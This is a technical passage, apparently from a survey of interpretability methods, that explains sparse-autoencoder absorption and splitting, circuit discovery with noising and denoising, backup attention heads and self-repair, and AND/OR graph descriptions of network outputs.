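A latent's strongest examples don't reveal absorption, because they all still contain the concept. The usual test therefore uses first letters, since we know which letter every word starts with. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes one version, in which a probe on the activations finds a direction for each letter. Further probes, limited to between one and ten latents, select the main latents for that letter. On the words that the first probe classifies correctly, the test measures how much of the letter direction the main latents supply. If they supply too little, the test counts what other latents contribute as absorption.

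Shi and colleagues report a detailed example from Chanin and colleagues, who introduced the test. In Gemma-2-2B, a latent for words that begin with S matched the probe well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would be perfect). It did not fire on the word "short", but a latent specific to that word did. The second latent's vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for S, but setting that latent to zero lowered the model's score for the letter S, relative to other letters, by more than 6. No other latent changed that score by as much as 0.5. When the researchers removed the S direction from the second latent's vector, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the latent for "short" had taken over part of the representation of "starts with S".

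Chanin and colleagues found average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across a large set of dictionaries, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues have several reservations about these figures. The rates depend on three thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by hand, and the test counts a case only if one absorbing latent dominates. Nobody has estimated the test's false positive rate. Chanin and colleagues tried the test on trained models only with first letters, and it detects nothing from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onwards, where the information about the letter has moved to another token.

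Even on this one task, the absorption rate varies widely. With ordinary TopK dictionaries that limit the number of active latents per batch rather than per input, Jin and colleagues measured 0.191 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.147 in Llama-3-8B and 0.007 in Qwen3-8B. They also obtained rates at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, presumably because their version of the test differs. An absorption rate is more useful for comparing dictionaries trained on the same layer than for estimating how many latents in a new dictionary are unreliable.

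### Changing the dictionary's size and seed

One check is to train dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer. If a small dictionary has one latent where a large one has five, and all five point in nearly the same direction as the one, splitting is the likely explanation. The comparison isn't decisive, because the small dictionary may have merged distinct but correlated features into one latent, which is called hedging. Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and found that adding latents unlike any in the smaller one improved its reconstruction. Adding all of these reduced the error by about 10%, so some of the extra latents carried new information.

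Another check is to train the autoencoder again with a different random seed. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in one dictionary of 3,072 had a counterpart in another, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues, also cited by Shi and colleagues, found that the recurring latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly responded to rare surface forms of words and had weak effects. As a group, though, these non-recurring latents occupied much the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run, as if each run represented the same information along different axes.

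A latent that does not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed is a poor candidate for one of the model's own realisations. But a latent that does reappear may still be an artefact, because every run uses the same loss, and if that loss favours absorption, absorption will recur.

It also matters whether the runs are independent. In Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a core of 197 latents remained after seven rounds of training on Gemma-2-2B. After each round, the researchers kept the latents that contributed most to the model's next-token predictions, then copied the weights that detect those latents into the next round and froze them. The core latents evidently stayed useful, but they were not learned from scratch in each round.

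Matching latents between dictionaries needs care as well. The cosine similarity of two decoder vectors and the tendency of two latents to fire together can disagree completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that either can be 1 while the other is 0, even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. They measure joint firing with

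ρ = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²]),

where h₁ and h₂ are the strengths of the two latents and E is the average over inputs. If a broad latent splits into ten equal parts that never overlap, each part scores only √0.1 ≈ 0.32 against the original. A search for close one-to-one matches would find none, although the ten parts together cover the original exactly.

They solve this by dividing each latent's weight (its average squared strength) among its counterparts. In the split, each part receives a tenth of the original's weight. Between dictionaries A and B above, a fifth of the "animal" latent's weight goes to B's dog latent, because dogs make up a fifth of the animals. These results hold when the comparison includes only the latents in question. In a full dictionary, thousands of other latents could also receive some of that weight.

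### Comparing effects and removing the union

Several latents can also be a correct description of the network. A single ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that one such latent can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's activations from all the others. Recall the case in which a concept has one group of activations at (3, 0) and another at (−3, 0), with activations that lack the concept around the origin. No single boundary has both groups on one side and the origin on the other, so an accurate dictionary needs two latents. (The same problem arises for features that lie on a circle, which a dictionary can only cover with many latents.)

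The analyst has to intervene on the network to tell this apart from splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that the inputs on which a latent fires don't show what it contributes to the output. A natural test is to remove each latent's contribution, record how the output changes, and compare the changes. But if two latents never fire on the same input, removing at least one of them has no effect on any given input. Suvorikova and colleagues' measure of causal similarity is then zero, so it makes the parts of a split look as different as two unrelated latents.

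A better test is to add the two latents' vectors, at equal strength, to the same inputs and compare the results. Each latent's effect can vary with context, so the analyst should also measure that variation across inputs. A difference between the two latents' effects means little if it is no larger than this variation.

The analyst should then remove the latents one at a time, remove them all together, and finally remove a single direction from the network's activations on every input. Only the last of these interventions separates an artefact from a set of realisations:

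| Intervention | One direction, several latents | Separate realisations |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one latent | Concept lost on that latent's inputs | Concept lost on that latent's inputs |
| Remove all the latents | Concept lost everywhere | Concept lost everywhere |
| Remove one latent's concept direction from all activations | Concept lost everywhere | Concept lost only on that latent's inputs |

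In the animal example, removing p from every activation removes "animal" from both cats and dogs, but in the earlier two-neuron example, with groups at (3, 0) and (0, 3), removing the first coordinate leaves the second group intact. The direction to remove is the part of a latent's vector that represents the concept, which may not be the whole vector. For example, the dog latent in dictionary B also contains c, so removing its full vector would leave a mixture of p and c behind. Subtracting the average activation of matched controls, as with clusters, gives a better estimate of the concept's direction.

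The second row of the table assumes that the latents contain the whole concept. If the behaviour persists after they are removed, the list may be missing a latent, or part of the concept may lie in the reconstruction error, which no latent represents. A test from Makelov and colleagues can help to separate these cases by replacing the autoencoder's reconstruction with its average and keeping the error. If the model can still do the task, the error carries information that the latents lack. A network may also recover the concept in a later layer through another pathway, which a dictionary trained on one layer can't reveal.

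### Dictionaries designed to resist splitting and absorption

Several newer designs change the training so that these artefacts are less likely. The method of Jin and colleagues, C²R, adds a penalty that depends on a whole batch of inputs. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar decoder vector and adds

ρ² × (‖z₁‖₂ + ‖z₂‖₂),

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, with negative values set to zero, and z₁ and z₂ list the strengths of the two latents across the batch. The norm ‖z‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares.

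Take a batch with 20 cats and 5 dogs. In dictionary A, the norms are √25 = 5 for p and √5 ≈ 2.24 for c, a total of 7.24. In dictionary B, they are √20 ≈ 4.47 and √10 ≈ 3.16, a total of 7.63. The batch penalty is lower for A, whereas the ordinary sparsity penalty was lower for B. The factor ρ², which is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, increases A's advantage.

This preference does not always hold. With 5 cats and 20 dogs, the totals would be 9.47 for A and 8.56 for B, and only the factor ρ² would still favour A. Jin and colleagues derive a threshold for the share of the parent that has leaked into the child's latent, above which the sum of norms discourages further leakage. They found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained dictionaries met the condition. By their formula, the threshold is about 10% at the median ratio of parent to child activity, so the sum of norms alone would not remove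 the last tenth of the leakage.

Five dictionaries of 65,536 latents were trained with each method on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. OrtSAE, one of the alternative methods, directly penalises similar decoder vectors. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder contains a series of nested dictionaries. Each must reconstruct the activation without the latents that come after it, so the earliest latents have to stay general.

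| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Similarity to nearest latent | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

The last column shows how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's output distribution when it replaces the activation, with 1 as a perfect score. C²R cut absorption by about two-thirds without lowering this score. Matryoshka cut absorption further but lowered the score by about 0.002. That loss seems acceptable for an analyst who wants to list realisations. Matryoshka also had the lowest absorption rate in Llama-3-8B, 0.035 against 0.041 for C²R, but C²R did better in Qwen3-8B.

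The evidence on splitting is much weaker. Ordinary Batch TopK already used only about 1.1 latents per letter, so there was little splitting to remove, and the confidence intervals of the four methods overlap. We can't tell from these results how C²R would handle a case like the ten latents for word order.

Jin and colleagues warn that C²R may suppress distinct features whose decoder vectors are moderately aligned. If a network has two realisations of a concept that point in similar directions, C²R could therefore merge them into one latent.

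*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns latents to parents in lower levels and lets a child fire only when its parent fires. A dog latent with "animal" as its parent can't silence that parent, because it would then be silent itself. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the lower levels also have to reconstruct the activation without the higher ones, which pushes the parent's vector towards what its children have in common.

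Joint firing alone would be a poor way to choose the pairs. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for time words, such as "today" and "morning", that was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Joint firing would make the political latent a child of the time latent. They therefore also train a probe for the child's concept and require both latents' vectors to align with the probe's direction. The time latent failed this test when paired with the political latent, but passed it when paired with two latents for more specific time words.

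In dictionaries of about 24,000 latents for GPT-2 small, Tree SAE did about as well as Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK. Tree SAE reconstructed the activations better than Matryoshka or TopK. But it had more unused latents than other designs, and some of its parent–child pairs still failed the probe test.

Child features of the same parent fired together less than 3.0% of the time. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the children represent different aspects of the parent. But feature splitting also produces low overlap, and the training imposes the tree of parents and children whether or not the network uses one, so an analyst still needs to run the intervention tests on the children before treating the parent as an OR of separate realisations.

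Training one of these trees took less than three hours on a single A100 GPU, so for a small model it is practical to train several designs on the same layer. A set of latents that recurs in TopK, Matryoshka and C²R dictionaries is a better candidate for the model's own realisations than one that recurs only when the same design is retrained with new seeds, because the three designs do not all tend to produce the same artefacts.

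## Finding alternative pathways that do the same job

Clusters and dictionaries each describe a single layer. To find pathways through several layers, analysts treat the network as a graph and interfere with the signals along its edges. The most common method often misses alternative pathways, because a network that loses one route can still use another.

### Circuits and interventions

In a language model, most nodes of the graph are *attention heads*, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, or *MLPs*, blocks of neurons that process each token separately. An edge runs from one component to another that takes its output as input. A *circuit* is a subgraph that carries out a task.

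In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to answer "Mary" in the sentences about Mary and John described earlier. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. *S-inhibition heads* then steer later heads away from "John", and three *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The full model averaged 3.56. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names, the logit difference was still 87% of the full model's.

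*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two ways to test a component. Both need a pair of prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" (clean) and "The Louvre is in" (corrupted). In *noising*, the analyst runs the model on the clean prompt but overwrites one activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the model stops answering "Rome", the clean activation was necessary. In *denoising*, the analyst runs the model on the corrupted prompt but overwrites one activation with its clean value. If the model answers "Rome" again, the clean activation was sufficient to restore the answer. Neither method finds components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as one that only detects that a city should come next.

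### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe circuits using three types of gate, each with several *senders* feeding one *receiver*. AND and OR gates combine their senders by the logic described earlier, while an ADDER gate sums its senders' contributions.

Suppose two senders each contribute 1 when their activation is clean and 0 when it is corrupted. Let s be the sum of their contributions. The formulas below follow Chen and colleagues' toy model, with the ADDER's two senders made equal for simplicity.

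| Gate | Receiver's output | Both clean | One clean | Neither clean | Effect of noising one | Effect of denoising one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(s − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − s) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | s | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising starts with both senders clean and corrupts one. In the OR gate, s falls from 2 to 1 but the output stays at 1, because the other sender is still clean. The same happens with either sender, so noising them one at a time finds neither. Denoising starts with both senders corrupted and restores one. In the AND gate, s rises from 0 to 1 but the output stays at 0, because the other sender is still corrupted.

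An analyst can therefore build one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compare their edges. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates.

The ADDER gate is needed because heads that promote the same answer aren't necessarily alternatives. Their effects may add up, so that each head makes a difference whether or not the others are active, whereas in an OR gate a second head makes no difference once the first is active. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that when several parts of a network produce one effect, their contributions often add up. He knew of no confirmed case in a large language model of fully redundant components that were active together.

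The rule assumes that the receiver connects directly to the output, since a gate in between could hide the receiver's effect. Long chains cause a related problem. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the results of the earlier steps.

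### Conditions on the rule

The labels depend on how many edges the analyst keeps in each circuit. If the noising circuit has 140 edges and the denoising circuit has 100, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit, and the rule will label them AND. Chen and colleagues kept a noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. When the denoising circuit was much smaller, the rule mislabelled many ADDER edges as AND, and when it was much larger, the rule mislabelled many as OR. Both errors were acceptably low when the circuits were about the same size, so Chen and colleagues require the two circuits to be of equal size.

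Because this condition requires the two circuits to be the same size, they must also have the same number of edges outside their overlap. The rule therefore returns equal numbers of AND and OR edges, whatever the network contains.

The labels also depend on how the analyst searches for edges. ACDC, an automatic method, tests edges one at a time and permanently removes those with little effect. When it applies noising to an OR gate, it removes the first sender it tests, because the other sender is enough on its own. It must then keep the other sender, so the search order determines which one it finds. Denoising finds both. Under the labeling rule, one sender is then OR and the other is ADDER. An analyst should therefore re-test any ADDER edge that shares a receiver with an OR edge, by noising it alone in an otherwise clean run.

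EAP, a faster method, multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the output, with all the other edges left in place. In the OR gate above, s is 2 in the clean run, where the output is flat, so EAP estimates no effect for either sender. In the corrupted run, s is 0 and the slope is 1, so EAP finds both. A third method, EdgePruning, learns which edges to keep under a limit on their number. With noising, it keeps one sender of an OR gate and drops the others, because keeping them would use up edges without improving the output.

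### Why a faithful circuit can be incomplete

A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's output on its own. It is *complete* if it includes every part that can help produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and joins them with an OR. Either circuit alone is faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out the other.

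To expose such omissions, they remove the same set of components, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compare the average logit differences, F. The *incompleteness score* is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

If C is one of the two parallel circuits and K contains all of C, nothing remains of C, but M can still do the task using the other circuit, so the score is large. A complete circuit has a small score for every possible K, but there are too many sets to test them all. For the Mary-and-John circuit, random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores, but a search for high-scoring sets found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference.

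Chen and colleagues use a simpler test, which removes the whole circuit from the model and measures how far performance falls. This test can miss part of an AND gate, because removing one of its senders disables the gate as thoroughly as removing both. They prove that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit that does best on the removal test needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. An analyst therefore has to run both tests to find the alternative pathways and the parts of each.

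### Experiments on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 small with three tasks. The first was the Mary-and-John task. The second was to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and the third was to continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself".

On the Mary-and-John task, they removed either one or two edges from a gate and measured how much the model's output distribution changed, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more. For OR gates, removing one edge did little, as the definition requires. The OR result is weak evidence, however, because the rule labels an edge OR only if the noising search left it out. A better test would remove all an OR gate's senders together and look for a sudden drop in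 performance.

On all three tasks, they compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits found by a combined method, which sums each edge's effects under noising and denoising. The circuits had 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit harmed the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits contained more of the model's alternative routes. The gap was largest for EAP, which can't find any OR edges by noising.

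Chen and colleagues also extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between pairs. Noising circuits differed from each other more than combined ones did. The table gives the number of extra differing edges on the Mary-and-John task.

| Circuit size | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edges | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 edges | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
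| 5,000 edges | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

We would expect this if noising picks one sender of each OR gate arbitrarily. But the combined version of EdgePruning averages two separately trained sets of scores, which would reduce random variation even in a network without OR gates.

In the Mary-and-John circuit that ACDC found, AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, *induction heads*, which look for what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, needed input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that record the previous token. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. OR gates usually linked components in nearby layers, while ADDER gates spanned longer distances, and the final output summed the contributions of the three name movers. The alternatives in this circuit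 are therefore mostly spare copies of one function, unlike the two dog-head pathways in InceptionV1, which handle different inputs.

The combined method improved completeness but generally not faithfulness. Its circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as circuits found by noising alone, except with EAP, where noising alone did clearly worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the practical benefit hard to demonstrate. The proportions of the gates also depended on the search method, so a count of OR gates is a poor estimate of how many alternatives the model has. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges. EdgePruning also found few AND edges, probably because it scores each edge separately and so divides the credit for a gate among its senders. ADDER gates contributed most to the output in every case.

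### Backup heads and pre-emption

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The team selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the output after the removal and called them *backup name movers*. Four closely resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

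These heads aren't needed to match the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without them, and without the heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name, came within 0.1 of that difference, while the fuller circuit came within 0.46.

Mueller explains the problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same time, taking away either one would not stop the bottle from breaking. This is *overdetermination*, and it corresponds to an OR gate with both inputs active. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. This is *pre-emption*, in which one cause masks another, and Mueller counts backup heads as an example.

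Denoising finds the senders of an OR gate but can miss a pre-empted component. Each sender's clean activation carries the signal, so copying that activation into a corrupted run restores the answer. A pre-empted component may not produce the signal at all during a clean run. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already predicting it. A clean activation from such a head may therefore carry little information about the name, so denoising would restore little.

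The solution is to remove the primary components first and then look for heads that have become more important. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, do this for every candidate head. Let z₀ be the model's normal output scores, and let z with a subscript be the scores after the removal of the components it names. For a primary set S and a candidate u, their score is

size(z_S − z_{S and u}) − size(z₀ − z_u).

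The first term is the effect of removing u after S has been removed, and the second is the effect of removing u from the normal model. The difference is large for a backup and zero for a head that matters equally in both conditions. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect in the normal model as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on those three quantities can distinguish the two.

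With the three name movers as S, the method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score based on the normal model reached 67%. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was not just finding heads that respond to any disturbance. The top of the ranking still contained errors, with an average precision of 0.557 (1 would be perfect). Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups lowered its incompleteness score when the name movers were removed from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a score of 0.50.

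### Backups and counterweights

A model can recover from the removal of a component without having a second way to compute the answer. GPT-2 small has two *negative heads* that lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are removed, there is less to suppress, so the negative heads lower the score by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to these two heads, although neither supplies the name "Mary".

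Researchers call all such recovery *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they removed a whole attention layer, a later layer compensated. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random, but McGrath and colleagues also observed it in models trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda extended the work to individual attention heads, using ordinary text and several models. They found that self-repair was imperfect and noisy, and that it depended partly on a small set of neurons that erase the output of earlier components.

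When other components partly compensate for a noised component, its effect falls between that of an OR gate and a sum. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on the Hydra effect, where later components typically recover about 70% of the loss. If a head contributes 1 logit and later components restore 0.7, noising the head lowers the logit by 0.3, compared with 0 in a perfect OR and 1 in a sum. Whether the head counts as part of an OR gate then depends on the analyst's threshold.

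Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, challenge the idea that compensating parts switch on at all. Instead of deleting a signal, they changed it by degrees. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set the core's signal to a level λ, where 1 is normal, 0 contains no information about truth, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the right verdict. The contributions fitted a straight line,

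E(λ) = own + γλ.

Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had contributions that varied with the strength of the core's signal, with a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, the slope was negative, so the unit contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units *counterweights*. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the contributions at intermediate levels with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, whereas a unit that switched on when the core failed would stay flat at first and then jump. Other smooth curves might fit equally well, and the sample included only units whose weights connect them to words for truth or falsehood.

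The search for separate realisations uses "own", a unit's contribution when λ is 0 and the core carries no information. For example, a unit with γ = −1.5 and own = 0.5 contributes −1 in the normal model but +0.5 when the core is uninformative. It therefore supports the right verdict by some other route and is a candidate for a second realisation. A unit with the same γ but own = −0.5 is not a candidate, because it works against the right verdict in both cases, though less strongly when the core is uninformative.

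In the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the line, all with negative slopes, which is compatible with their being genuine backups. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers raised the backup name movers' contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups were therefore active in the normal model and could supply the name without the name movers, so they count as separate realisations under the working rule given at the start.

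Some recovery involves no particular component, because language models rescale their activations before the final output, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. This effect seems to be minor in these experiments. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed, their method's success rate at finding the backups was 98% instead of 94%. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling.

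### Evidence from larger models

The evidence for backups in larger models is mixed. Gong and colleagues applied their method to induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The heads it selected completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five. They also compared the method's scores with a direct measure of how much each head repaired, across twelve sets of removed heads in four groups. The two rankings correlated positively for eleven of the sets, but the average correlation was only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect. The method is at least fast, since scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU.

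*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the recovery into parts. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, one kind of response by the remaining components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits recovered. With twenty or more removed, that response was at least twice as large as a separate "release" effect. Self-repair may therefore have more than one mechanism, whereas Ahmad and colleagues propose a single explanation. The paper also reports compensation when the weights of certain heads were stored at deliberately low precision, so the effect isn't limited to complete removal.

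A search for a backup circuit can also find none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits for animacy, or whether something is alive, in four models, removed each circuit, and ran the same search on what remained. The new circuits could barely reproduce the models' behaviour. The search could have missed a backup that was spread over many more edges or that responds to different examples. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that non-overlapping circuits for one task can exist, so a task isn't guaranteed to have only one circuit.

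All such tests need a control for the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) provides one for a vision model by comparing the removal of a block with changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. The model's compensation depended on the block's content, which is better evidence of redundancy than recovery alone.

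### Alternatives that handle different inputs

The methods described so far test for alternative pathways that can work on the same input. Pathways that handle different inputs produce a different pattern of results. Suppose half of the prompts use pathway A, half use pathway B, and the two join in an OR. On any one prompt, only one pathway carries the signal, so noising it removes the answer and denoising it restores the answer. Averaged over all the prompts, each pathway has half of the full effect under both interventions, so Chen and colleagues' rule would label both ADDER.

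Standard circuit discovery methods average an edge's score over all the examples and return one circuit, which assumes that the model processes every example in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) identifies this averaging as a general weakness. Mueller describes a case from Pythia-70M, a small language model, in which continuing numbered lists looked like one behaviour but came from two mechanisms. One promotes the next item in any ordered sequence, and the other copies elements of earlier lists in the same text.

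A model may also use several mechanisms at once on a single input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that some models run more than one algorithm in parallel for the same task. An analyst can first group the examples, for instance by the activation clusters described earlier, and then run both noising and denoising within each group. If different groups yield different circuits, the analyst can test each circuit on the other groups' examples to see whether it works only on its own group. Removing each group's circuit and searching again within that group can then reveal backups.

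## Describing a concept with an AND/OR graph

An AND/OR graph is a diagram of a rule like the earlier one for "grocery store". Each AND or OR is a node, and its parts are the node's children. The format comes from research on automated problem solving. Suppose a problem P can be solved either by solving both Q and R or by solving S alone. The tree for P has Q, R and S as children, with an arc joining Q and R to show that they form one method. If solving either T or U is enough to solve Q, P has three complete solutions: {T, R}, {U, R} and {S}.

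Computer vision researchers later used such graphs as grammars for images. An AND node breaks an object into parts, such as a face into eyes, nose and mouth, and an OR node lists alternative forms of a part, such as an open or a closed eye. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) use the graph to describe an existing network, extracting it from how the network's output changes when they hide parts of the input.

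Each graph describes the network's output on one input, such as a sentence. Ren and colleagues call each combination of variables in the graph an "interactive concept". Below, *pattern* means such a combination, and "concept" keeps its earlier meaning. The concept here is usually the class that the network is scoring.

### From masked inputs to a graph

The analyst first divides the input into n variables. In a sentence, each word can be one variable. For pictures of handwritten digits, Ren and colleagues cut each digit into eight connected parts by hand. The analyst then chooses a number, v, to represent the network's output. For classifiers with several classes, Ren and colleagues use the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class.

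Next, the analyst runs the network on every masked version of the input. Masking a variable means replacing its value with a neutral *baseline*, such as its average over the dataset. An input with n variables has 2ⁿ masked versions, counting the one where every variable is kept. Let v(S) be the output when only the variables in the set S keep their real values.

For each set S, the analyst then computes the *Harsanyi dividend*,

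w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The measure comes from game theory, where it gives what a group of players earns together beyond what its smaller groups already earn. For a pair of variables, it is

w({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅),

where v(∅) is the output with everything masked. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", the set {take, it, easy} has a considerable effect, because the three words together mean "calm down". Masking any one of them removes the effect.

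Each dividend is the weight of an AND, since it counts only when every variable in S is present. The network's output on a masked input exactly equals the sum of the dividends of all sets whose variables are all unmasked. Ren and colleagues prove that no other set of AND weights matches the output on every masked input. When everything is masked, only the empty set contributes, so its weight must equal v(∅). When one variable is unmasked, its weight is the only unknown in the sum, so the output determines it. The same argument then determines the weights of pairs and larger sets.

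The full list has 2ⁿ patterns, most of them weak. Ren and colleagues prune it by repeatedly dropping the pattern whose removal least increases the squared error over all the masked inputs. They don't refit the remaining weights, so those weights keep their meaning as dividends. For most networks they studied, 10 to 100 patterns were enough to approximate the output.

Patterns often share some of their variables. To simplify the graph, Ren and colleagues turn shared subsets into nodes of their own, using the principle of *minimum description length*, which prefers the summary that takes the fewest bits to write down. They minimise

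L = −κ Σₘ p(m) log p(m) − Σₛ p(S) Σₘ∈ₛ log p(m).

Here m runs over the building blocks, which are the single variables and any merged groups. The probability p(m) is proportional to the total absolute weight of the patterns that use m directly, and p(S) is proportional to the absolute weight of pattern S. The factor κ is 10 divided by the total absolute weight of all patterns. The first term is the description length of the set of building blocks, and the second is the average length of describing a pattern with them.

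Suppose that pruning leaves two patterns, {left eye, right eye, nose} and {left eye, right eye, mouth}, each with a weight of 5, so that κ is 1. Each eye has a probability of 1/3, and the nose and mouth have 1/6 each. The building blocks take 1.92 bits and a pattern takes 5.75, for a total of 7.67. Merging the two eyes into one node gives that node a probability of 1/2 and the nose and mouth 1/4 each. The building blocks then take 1.5 bits and a pattern takes 3, for a total of 4.5, so the merger is worthwhile. The algorithm keeps adding the group that saves the most bits per variable in the group. It stops when no group saves bits or when the best group occurs in only one pattern.

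The analyst can then draw the graph with the variables at the bottom, the merged groups above them, and each pattern as an AND node with its weight. The root adds up the weights of the active patterns, like the ADDER gate described earlier. Ren and colleagues call the root a "noisy OR", but it is not a strict OR. The merging step uses only the list of patterns and their weights, so a merged node for "both eyes" doesn't show that the network has an internal state for both eyes.

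### Why an OR needs its own term

Take a function of two variables that outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is present and 0 if both are masked. The dividends are

- w({x₁}) = 1 − 0 = 1,
- w({x₂}) = 1 − 0 = 1,
- w({x₁, x₂}) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

| Variables kept | x₁ OR x₂ | From {x₁} | From {x₂} | From {x₁, x₂} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
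| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

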